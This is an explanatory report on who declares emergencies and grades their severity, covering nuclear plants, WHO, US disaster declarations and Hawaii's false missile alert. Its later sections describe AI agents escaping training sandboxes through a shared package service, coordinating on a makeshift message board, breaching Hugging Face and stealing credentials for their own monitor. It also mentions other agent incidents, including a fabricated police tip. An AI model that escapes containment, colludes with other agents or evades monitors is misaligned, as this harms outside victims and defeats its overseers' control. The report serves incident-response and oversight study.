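The person in charge can still use some judgement. If an event fits no preset level but reasonably meets the definition of a class, they can declare that class anyway. If a plant is about to cross a threshold, the Nuclear Energy Institute advises declaring as though it already had. Judgement therefore mostly adds reasons to declare and seldom allows anyone to ignore a threshold, although planned maintenance that crosses one as expected does not require a declaration.

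When several thresholds are exceeded at once, the highest class applies, and two Alerts do not add up to a higher class. This rule is simple, but Alerts at two neighbouring reactors could strain a shift's staff much more than one Alert would. The person in charge would have to use judgement to declare a higher class for that reason.

In NRC training slides on a plant's emergency procedure, the shift manager, the senior person running the plant at that hour, makes the initial declaration, a duty that "Cannot be delegated". The shift manager can't hand it to a subordinate, but it passes to an emergency director once staff have arrived at the technical support centre, a separate room from which specialists assist the operators. The rule also means that staff don't have to search for the right person in the middle of the night.

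The shift manager has other work when declaring an emergency. Under the NRC's draft staffing plan, *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2*, the shift manager also commands the whole response until relieved. Sexton was in a similar position in Manchester, where an inspectorate's warning about overload could go unheeded. Since 2011, however, American regulations have required each plant to show in advance, by detailed analysis, that people on shift have no other duties that would keep them from doing their emergency tasks on time.

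Shift managers also work for the company that a declaration may embarrass. Preset levels partly protect them, because a manager who declares a General Emergency can point to the reading that required it. State and local authorities receive the plant's recommendation and decide whether to evacuate a town. This division matters because an evacuation can itself injure people, which is also why the Nuclear Energy Institute warns against overestimating a threat.

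### Three Mile Island and the 15-minute limit

At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. A supervisor declared a site emergency at 6:56, and the station manager, Gary Miller, declared a general emergency at 7:24. By then the core was badly damaged, and state officials had known about the accident for less than half an hour.

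A deadline for declaring would not by itself have saved those three hours, because the operators had misdiagnosed the problem. Thresholds fixed in advance are more useful in such a case, because staff can act on a dangerous reading before they can explain it.

The accident led the NRC to rewrite its rules for emergency planning in 1980. The new rules set 16 planning standards, including the standard scheme of classes, so a county official who heard "Site Area Emergency" could expect it to mean much the same at any plant. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, had recommended that FEMA take over responsibility for planning outside the plants. The president made that change in December 1979, according to the federal regulations (in a copy published by CustomsMobile).

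The NRC's *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) traces the 15-minute limit to a 1995 staff position, written after some plants had failed to declare an actual emergency and others had classified events without urgency. The staff considered 15 minutes a reasonable time for assessing and classifying an event, and thought a delay of that length would barely affect the response. The limit is therefore based on informed judgement rather than on measurements of the best time. In 2011 the NRC made it binding by requiring plants to maintain the capability to meet it.

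The 15 minutes begin when a reading, alarm or report that matches an action level first becomes available to any operator qualified to assess it. They include the time spent checking whether the instrument is faulty and, if someone in another building makes the declaration, passing on the information. The 15 minutes don't begin when a security guard sees smoke, because a guard's job is to report it to the control room, not to assess it. For a few thresholds that depend on laboratory or dose calculations, the 15 minutes begin when the result is ready.

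Some thresholds include a duration, such as a fire still burning 15 minutes after detection. If the alarm sounds at 03:00 and the plant's fire brigade puts the fire out by 03:10, the threshold is not met. If the fire is still burning at 03:15, the shift manager must declare an emergency at the first opportunity and cannot take another 15 minutes to decide. If the brigade reports at 03:05 that it can't control the fire, the NRC encourages an immediate declaration but does not require one.

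The NRC applies the same time limit to all four emergency classes. During the consultation on the 2011 rule, some commenters wanted more time for an Unusual Event because less is at stake. The agency replied that nobody knows which class an event belongs to until it has been classified. A severe accident may also go straight to a high class without passing through the lower ones. Software firms that allow more time for minor incidents have the same problem, since they can't know an incident is minor until they have classified it.

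Plants may not use the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid declaring an emergency. However, the Nuclear Energy Institute treats the threshold as not met if an operator corrects a rapidly developing fault before the shift manager finishes the declaration, for example by manually starting a pump that failed to start automatically. This exception prevents needless warnings, but it also gives shift managers a reason to fill in the form slowly. It doesn't cover events that matter even after they are over, such as an earthquake or a reactor's failure to shut down automatically.

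The NRC can also accept a later declaration in a real emergency if staff were busy with something more urgent for public safety, the plant could not have foreseen and prevented the delay, and the delay neither significantly affected measures to protect the public nor denied local authorities the chance to act.

Once a plant has declared an emergency, it must be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. They may therefore not hear of it until half an hour after the first clear reading, compared with three hours in 1979.

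NRC inspectors treat emergency classification as one of the four planning standards that matter most to public safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, a draft of its next guidance, says that a plant's response remains open to inspection even if the plant withdraws its notice of an emergency, and that assessors judge the response on what the operator could have known at the time. This is fairer than judging by the outcome, and it gives shift managers who expect such a review less reason to fear declaring early.

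### The Director-General and the experts

Preset levels work at a reactor because engineers know how it fails. When a new disease appears, its source and death rate may be unknown, and the affected country's government may be reluctant to discuss it. WHO, the health agency of the United Nations, therefore relies much more on judgement.

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, an outbreak must be an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may require a coordinated response. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event on its territory may qualify. The Director-General consults that country and convenes an Emergency Committee of outside specialists, at least one of whom should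 be nominated by the affected country. The committee advises, but the Director-General makes the final decision. The regulations set no deadline for the process as a whole.

The declaration has fewer automatic effects than its name suggests. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers, but governments may ignore them. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The Director-General can also end the emergency, again after hearing the committee.

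The Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how slow a declaration could be. Guinea confirmed its outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic out of control. Margaret Chan, then WHO Director-General, did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal messages obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. A review panel commissioned by WHO later called the delay unjustifiable. The emergency committee can hardly be blamed for the earlier months because it did not meet until August, and whoever decides when to ask for its advice also has some control over when a declaration can happen.

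In January 2020 the committee met in time but could not agree whether the new coronavirus in Wuhan was an emergency. Its members split almost evenly at the meeting on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, did not declare one. He did so on 30 January, after the committee met again and recommended it. Confirmed cases worldwide had risen in that week from about 580 to about 7,800.

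The harm done by the week's delay is hard to estimate. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic in 2021 thought WHO could have declared an emergency at the first meeting, but it also found that too many governments waited through February to see what would happen. An early declaration achieves little if nobody acts on it, which is the problem *r* represents in the threshold formula.

The Director-General can overrule the committee. In July 2022 nine of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six favoured it, and Tedros declared one anyway. He had the same legal power in January 2020. A Director-General who hesitates because the committee is divided is therefore still responsible for hesitating.

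The committee struggled in 2020 partly because it had only two options, and it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. When countries amended the regulations in June 2024, they instead added a level above the existing emergency. The new level, a "pandemic emergency", is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt society or the economy, or be at high risk of doing both, and it must require faster and broader international action. The Director-General declares this level too. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States had rejected them. The new level gives WHO a clearer way to describe a catastrophe, but a committee that is unsure about a small outbreak still has no lower level to recommend.

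### The president and the governor

In the United States, the president decides whether a flood or hurricane is a major disaster. Under the Stafford Act of 1988, a governor normally has to request the declaration within 30 days and show that the damage exceeds what state and local governments can handle. FEMA assesses the request and advises the president, who has no deadline and need not follow the advice. Approval makes federal money and other help available, and the governor can appeal a denial. Declarations usually don't need to be cancelled, because the aid programmes close as their work ends. Waiting for a decision matters less than it would at a nuclear reactor, since local crews are already rescuing people and the president can declare a more limited "emergency" before a hurricane arrives. Voters can hold the president to account for these decisions, but this also gives the president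 a reason to please them. The political scientist Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that states closely contested in presidential elections received more disaster declarations than safe ones.

### Hawaii's missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that people should take shelter immediately. The agency was holding an exercise, which ran without enough supervision because supervisors on the outgoing and incoming shifts had misunderstood each other. A warning officer mistook the exercise for a real attack and sent the alert. Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human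 error*.

Hawaii's formal arrangement for missile alerts was close to the one at nuclear plants. A designated officer was on shift, and the trigger was a specific message from the US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that notifies Hawaii of real missile threats. But the warning officer could alert the whole state without checking whether the message was genuine, whereas a nuclear shift manager has to verify an indication before declaring an emergency.

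According to MPR News (2018), the agency told Governor David Ige at 8:09 that the alert was false, two minutes after sending it. It posted a correction on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20. Ige did not repeat the correction until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password. A correction reached phones and television stations through the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false warning and at least 36 minutes after the agency knew that no missile was coming.

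Very little of the delay came from uncertainty. Pacific Command quickly verified that there was no threat, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. The agency could cancel the alert in its software, but this only stopped the system from sending it to more phones and did not tell anyone that it was false. The agency had no prepared correction, and its officials phoned FEMA to ask whether they could send one through the alert system, although they did not need permission. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified to the Senate on behalf of the FCC that the delay had worsened widespread panic.

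None of the other arrangements would obviously have done better. If anyone on the agency's staff could send alerts, false ones would probably be more common. Waiting for an expert committee would have prevented the mistake, but a missile from North Korea could reach Hawaii in about 20 minutes. Requiring the governor's approval would have made the warning depend on reaching one busy person. That morning, he took 15 minutes to repeat a message he already knew was true.

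Hawaii soon began requiring two people to send an alert. How much this helps depends on whether they err independently. Suppose an officer mistakes an exercise for an attack once in 1,000 exercises. If a second officer's errors are independent and equally rare, both will be wrong once in a million exercises. But if the second officer hears the same confusing message and agrees with a mistaken colleague half the time, both will be wrong once in 2,000. A short call to Pacific Command is a better check than a colleague in the same room because it brings in a separate source of information. If the attack were real, the call would take perhaps one of the 20 minutes.

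### The right to lower the level

The officer in Hawaii was clearly authorized to raise the alarm, but the agency had not worked out who could withdraw it or how. PagerDuty's page on severity levels has a similar gap.

There are practical reasons to raise and lower a level at different probabilities of danger. If that probability were all that mattered, both should happen at the cost ratio worked out for Larkbill. But a level that rises and falls every few minutes confuses everyone who has to act on it. Mistakes in lowering a level can also be worse than mistakes in raising it, because people who have left a shelter may not go back. Fear of blame can keep a level up too long, and a manager who is losing money from the emergency may want to end it too soon.

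Responders ending a real emergency, unlike those retracting a false one, usually have time to check that the danger has passed, and waiting for a second opinion does little harm. A nuclear plant terminates a General Emergency and begins recovery without stepping down through the lower classes, presumably because the authorities may by then have evacuated people, who need a plan for returning home rather than a lower classification. Covid-19 remained an international emergency from January 2020 until May 2023, and the Emergency Committee met 15 times before it ended. The recommendations expired after three months, so WHO had to keep reconsidering whether the emergency should continue.

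A retraction should be as quick as the declaration it corrects. During Hawaii's false missile alert, each minute of delay kept frightened people in bathtubs and storm drains needlessly. Anyone on duty who has confirmation from an independent source, such as Pacific Command, should be able to retract a warning, whether or not they sent it. The retraction message should be written in advance. Hawaii partly adopted this approach after the false alarm by adding a command that could send a cancellation within seconds.

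Some cases are harder because keeping the severity level high is itself dangerous, as Operation Plato could be for the wounded in Manchester. Sexton could not responsibly end it on a hunch or leave it unreviewed for an hour. Such a declaration needs a second person whose only task is to find out whether the threat is real, and who has the authority to end the declaration if it isn't.

The nuclear arrangement comes closest of the four to combining speed with expertise, but it depends on thresholds that took decades of engineering to write. WHO's experts can consider a danger that nobody has measured before, but this takes days or months.

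| | Anyone on the staff (software firms) | Officer on shift (US nuclear plants) | Official advised by experts (WHO) | Elected leader (US disasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes if somebody acts; no deadline | Within 15 minutes of the first clear indication | Days once the committee meets, but it may meet months late | No deadline; often days or weeks after the damage |
| Expertise | Depends on who notices | Trained operators using preset levels | Specialists in the disease | FEMA advises a leader who is not an expert |
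| Independence | Weak; staff may want the help or fear the review | The plant's owner employs the officer, but preset levels limit its influence | The official answers to governments that a declaration may harm | Weak; the leader has elections to win |
| Accountability | A postmortem inside the firm; nobody has a duty to declare | A named officer has the duty, and the NRC inspects | Outside reviews, often long afterwards | Voters, who judge many other things too |
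| Ease of cancelling | Easy; the commander sends a message | Clear rules for each class; strictest for a General Emergency | One official can do it after taking advice; recommendations lapse after three months | Rarely necessary; aid ends as the work does |

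## How AI developers have graded and escalated their own incidents

A shift manager at a nuclear plant can compare a reading with a threshold that engineers set long before. AI developers have few such thresholds, and their systems can cause an incident by doing things nobody asked for. One case with an unusually full public record occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions themselves) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had monitors and on-call staff, and a monitor raised an alert two weeks before the attack. Staff investigated the alert but misjudged how serious it was, and what they learned did not reach the people in charge of the next response.

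### Early signs in May

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the trouble back to that spring, when the company was training its agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to break out through an internal service that supplies software packages. On 12 May a second agent, which needed a missing file, left a note on the same service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service.

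At about that time, roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The report does not say whom the team told or whether anyone gave the activity a severity level.

Under GitLab's rule for near misses, the failed attempt of 8 May would have received the same grade as a successful one. That grade might have drawn attention to the package service 18 days before an attempt succeeded, but only if somebody had noticed the failure. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' recorded reasoning and found that the agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run. Staff who judge one event at a time can easily miss such a trend, and a log of near misses could have helped reveal it.

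### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

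In the Google Home case, developers resumed a release because they had mistaken the fault for a different one. OpenAI's responders identified the cause correctly but misjudged the incident's severity, and OpenAI does not say why. They may have found signs of hacking unremarkable during a hacking test, but the agents' task was to attack targets inside the test, and the package service was not one of them.

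Under the threshold formula, even a small probability of a real escape can justify a stop. Suppose, using invented amounts, that pausing the evaluation would have cost $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that an early response to a real escape would have saved $5 million. With *r* at 1, staff should stop once the probability of an escape reaches 1%. If the people who took over had only a one in five chance of recognising the problem, *r* would be 0.2 and the threshold would be 5%. Staff who had already seen agents coordinating outside their task would have struggled to defend an estimate below 5%.

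Stopping ExploitGym might not have prevented the July attack. Agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before, and many other training and test runs used the same service. A stop would have helped mainly if it had led OpenAI to study the message board before starting again.

### The restart of 7 July

The agents kept control of the package service for another week, and late on 4 July their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders found that an intruder had administrator access. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt version online and blocked the weakness that had given agents this access. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed that day. Evaluations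 resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again, and they later exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw.

As a response to a compromised server, this was quick and fairly thorough. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of agents communicating with each other. The responders of 27 June had known about the board for eight days, and the internal team had seen it in May. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In his timeline, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the outage, though staff could have done that without reading them.

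OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the restart. Whoever approved it was probably judging whether a server was safe to use again, but the harder problem was that a set of agents had learned to work together to get around their limits. The problem first appeared as an outage, and an outage seems to be over once the service works.

Ordinary severity scales would have made this mistake more likely, because they mostly measure harm to a firm's own customers, and OpenAI reports that its customers' data and its products were never affected. On a strict reading of PagerDuty's or Atlassian's criteria, the failure of an internal package service would rank low, and an agent breaking into another company would barely count. OpenAI needed a scale based on what the agents were doing as well as who they had harmed.

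### How OpenAI learned of its own role

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production workers (processes that serve datasets to users) and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to Willison's timeline, Hugging Face had attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents. Anyone who knew both this and what responders had found on 27 June would have had reason to suspect a connection, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have made it.

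At 12:03 on 19 July a monitor detected unusual activity in accounts linked to the package service, and staff later traced it to ExploitGym. They began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own cloud storage. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

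On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking for help with what looked like a separate problem, which Willison calls his favourite detail. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

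OpenAI recognised its role 23 days after the June alert, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It then took more than a week to shut everything down. By 23 July staff had reported stopping all work that used the family of models involved. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it. On 29 July it stopped another version from the family that staff had found later.

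### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has expanded the monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions. They aim to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. According to OpenAI, these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and a different monitor had already raised an alert 14 days before the attack, so an extra alert might not have been enough even if the estimate is right.

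The rule for what staff do after a page is probably the more important change. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. On 27 June the staff looked for a reason to stop and found none that convinced them. Under the new rule they would have been expected to pause, because they had confirmed that the activity was real and so could not have called the alert false. The rule would still have applied only if a person or a monitor had treated the alert as severe.

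The same rule could have limited the damage on 19 July. With 30 minutes for the notification and another 30 for the investigation, OpenAI would have paused the evaluation by 13:03, before the theft of the 956 secrets, which its chronology records at 14:43. This assumes that OpenAI applies the rule to every monitor. The report sets out the rule for the monitors that read reasoning, but the alert that day came from a general security tool.

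"Conclusively" is a demanding standard, and OpenAI doesn't say how many severe alerts it expects. If false alerts stop research several times a week, researchers who lose work will want a narrower definition of "severe". Narrowing it would weaken the rule in a less noticeable way than ignoring a page. OpenAI should record which alerts staff remove from the severe category and why, as well as how often they pause a run.

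OpenAI is also writing a scale for behaviour that suggests a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its developer intended. The triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing another organisation's security. Each severity level will have its own response. For training runs, OpenAI plans separate thresholds for problems to be contained immediately, corrected during training or corrected before the next run. Under this scheme, a message board could trigger a response before it had harmed anyone.

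### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

OpenAI allows on-call staff who are paged for a severe alert to end the experiment, including at night. It is building tools that let them halt evaluations by task or by type of agent. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The 30-minute rule applies to safety, security and research teams together, and OpenAI's report does not name a single role that decides if they disagree. A researcher may be sure that an alert is false while a security engineer is not. Read literally, the rule favours the security engineer, because the teams have not reached a conclusive answer. But each team may assume that another has paused the run, much as senior officers at Uvalde assumed that somebody else was in command. The automatic cut-off would deal with cases where nobody responds, but not with confusion among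 people who have all responded.

OpenAI has published less about restarting. It reviews each workload separately and requires restrictions on the workload's environment, network access and monitoring, but it doesn't say who gives the final approval. It lists "approving restoration" among the decision rights it still has to clarify, along with pausing activity, isolating systems and notifying affected parties. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which assesses its models and safeguards and makes recommendations to its leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. Either could review a restart during the day, but the report does not make either responsible for approving one.

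### Delays at other developers

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own, which other outsiders may be unable to do. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluations that OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half affected somebody outside the developer. The writer's own tally is over 80. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the article's figures for particular delays are specific enough to compare.

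| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 9 days from the start until OpenAI recognised its role and informed Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government system | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia |
| A Claude model sends a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days until detection |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | About four months until Google confirmed it |

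These intervals end at different points, so they can't be used to rank the companies. A developer might detect an incident on day 1 and tell the victim on day 84, or detect it on day 83 and tell the victim immediately. Readers need both the detection and notification dates to tell whether the monitors or the managers were slow.

Long delays in telling victims can also destroy evidence. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. A victim that learns of an incident 84 days later has six days to save the logs, and one that learns after four months may have nothing left to examine. The incident is then harder to grade, because the developer knows what its agent attempted, but only the victim's records show what the agent did there.

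In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the instructions told the models they were in an offline simulation. Staff who believed the same thing could have mistaken the log of a real break-in for that of a successful exercise. On-call staff therefore need to check whether a test is isolated before they lower an alert's severity on that basis.

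### The October key practices

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published guidance on incidents of this kind, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson,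 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during tests of AI models.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside is affected. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. By these definitions, the failed escape of 8 May was probably a near-miss. The activity responders found on 27 June was almost certainly a control incident, since the agents had left the scope of their task and were moving through OpenAI's network.

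The definitions do not settle how serious either event was. The agencies ask each organisation to establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for both control incidents and near-misses. They add that some of the practices may apply only at certain severity levels, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, developers will have to write their own, and counts of severe control incidents will be no easier to compare across companies than counts of SEV-1 outages are. Each company also has to decide who applies its scale when an alert arrives at night.

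The word "uninstructed" also makes severity depend on cause, because it excludes actions an agent takes on instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). The distinction helps investigators, since an outside attack and a fault in the model need different remedies. But an engineer who sees an agent copying passwords cannot tell within minutes which is happening. The agent has to stop in either case, so responders should not wait for the answer before setting the severity level.

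The agencies want developers to adopt a control policy that sets out in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and is enforced automatically. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the events that should have shutdown policies: unintended activity, failures of control, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. The developer should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

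A preset shutdown policy works much like an emergency action level at a reactor. If OpenAI had required any evaluation to stop when its agents communicated outside permitted channels, the staff on 27 June would have needed to establish only whether this was happening, which they had already done. Including monitors also seems wise, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for one.

Restarting is meant to be harder. Before agents run again, the developer should check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. It should record the decision and the remaining risk, and start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

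OpenAI's experience suggests that these safeguards have limits. A replay of the June intrusion against the rebuilt package service would presumably have failed, as the three attempts on 6 July did, and the repair would have looked successful. But after those attempts, the agents found another way out. Replaying an old attack tests only the repair, so developers also need people or AI systems to look for new routes. The agencies recommend such testing, but they recommend using AI systems only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

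The second limit is that senior leaders can assess only the risks they have heard about. On 7 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, so their approval would have added little. Whoever asks for a restart should have to show them every open alert about the same agents, including those that staff decided not to act on.

The practices also ask for drills and for structured risk assessments before a run begins. A drill could test the step that failed at OpenAI by giving one shift a worrying but ambiguous finding and checking whether the next shift and its managers hear about it.

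A risk assessment may lead a developer to treat a model as above a capability threshold "as a precaution", before tests have proved it, for the same reasons that support declaring an incident early. This matters particularly for tests like ExploitGym, which a developer runs because it doesn't yet know how capable the model is. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A precautionary grade would have been a reason to isolate the models more strictly. It could also have made the on-call staff more suspicious on 27 June, but they would still have had to grade the event themselves.

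The TechRadar piece objects that the document neglects the victims, none of whom were training or testing an agent when it reached them. This fairly describes the document's intended readers, though the agencies also ask developers to notify affected parties and to create channels for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face could have used such a channel on 16 July if it had known which developer to contact.

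### NIST's workshop

NIST gathered more general advice at a workshop on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. The workshop took place two days after the first note appeared on OpenAI's message board and two months before the attack became public, so the participants were not reacting to the attack.

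Several of their concerns still apply to this case. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that has access to many tools and services, and that responders may also need to revoke its credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. Participants also warned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. This further weakens the replay test, because an agent that stays within its limits once may not do so again.

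Participants also worried that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. On 11 July OpenAI's agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials on the message board, where other agents could use them. Responders with 30 minutes to assess an alert would still have had four minutes left. An automatic shutdown could have acted within those 26 minutes if somebody had already decided what would trigger it.

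MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Incidents of the second kind need different severity criteria. Microsoft says in its guidance on incident response for AI systems that a model giving inaccurate medical advice presents a very different risk from the same model giving inaccurate trivia. The technical fault may be identical, so the person grading the incident has to find out who relied on the answer and for what.

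## Who is in charge when several firms and governments are involved

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop the agents and Hugging Face had the records of their actions, but neither company could direct the other's staff. JFrog had to repair the software the agents had exploited. No official was in charge of all three companies. Firefighters, oil companies and cybersecurity agencies have often faced the same problem, and the American solution for physical emergencies is unified command.

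### How unified command works

Suppose a freight train carrying chlorine derails on the border between two counties. Each county's fire chief has authority over one end of the wreck, and a state environmental agency has authority over the river beside it. Under unified command, each of the three organisations appoints a commander, and the commanders jointly do the job of a single incident commander.

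The firms and governments involved first decide which of them will share command. According to the US Coast Guard's handbook for incident managers, an organisation must have legal authority or responsibility for the incident, and the incident must affect its own area. It must also have a major part of the response to manage and the resources to take part. Its representative must be able to commit staff and money on the spot. A neighbouring town that lends two fire engines wouldn't qualify, and would work with the commanders through a liaison officer.

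The commanders then meet at one command post. Each explains what their organisation must do by law and what it cannot do, and together they write one list of objectives in order of priority. At the derailment, they might agree to evacuate the nearest streets by 14:00, plug the leak by 18:00 and keep contaminated water out of the river throughout. These objectives go into a single action plan.

Next they choose one operations chief, usually from the organisation with the most at stake or the best-qualified staff. Everyone who works on the wreck follows that chief's directions, whichever organisation employs them. Each firefighter still has exactly one supervisor, which preserves unity of command even though several people share the top job. If each organisation kept its own operations chief, one crew could open a valve while another closed it, despite the joint plan.

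The commanders try to reach agreement rather than vote. If they can't agree, the handbook advises them to defer to the member whose organisation has primary jurisdiction over the disputed issue. The environmental agency would normally decide a dispute about the river, and the fire chief one about entering the wreck. This works less well when both have jurisdiction, as when spraying water on the gas cloud may protect the town but pollute the river. Commanders who still can't agree have to ask their superiors, which takes time.

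### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days, and government scientists later estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil had escaped.

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for a spill must clean it up and pay for it, but a federal official directs the work. At sea, this is a Coast Guard officer. In the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, BP therefore had a seat in the unified command, along with the Coast Guard, other federal agencies and the affected states. On 29 April the homeland security secretary declared a "spill of national significance". This allowed the government to appoint a national incident commander, and it chose Admiral Thad Allen.

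The government needed BP's equipment and engineers because the well was about 1,500 metres down and it had nothing of its own that could close it. When journalists asked why the government didn't push BP aside, Allen said this would raise the question, "to replace them with what?"

A presidential commission reported in January 2011 that the government had been unprepared to oversee the closing of a deepwater well. In the first weeks, federal officials checked BP's plans for safety hazards but did not try to judge whether the plans would work or to suggest others. The government had the legal power to direct BP but could make little use of it while only BP understood the options. The commission found that supervision improved after Steven Chu, the energy secretary, brought in government scientists who made BP justify its choices.

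By July this arrangement could handle a difficult decision. BP had fitted a cap that could seal the well, but the scientists feared that oil might then escape through damaged pipe and burst through the seabed. Before the test, they agreed that a pressure below 6,000 pounds per square inch would suggest a leak and require reopening the well, while one above 7,500 would suggest that the well was sound. The reading was about 6,600. Overnight, a scientist at the U.S. Geological Survey worked out that an undamaged well could give this reading if the reservoir had lost enough oil. Allen let BP keep the cap closed, but BP needed a new approval every 24 hours.

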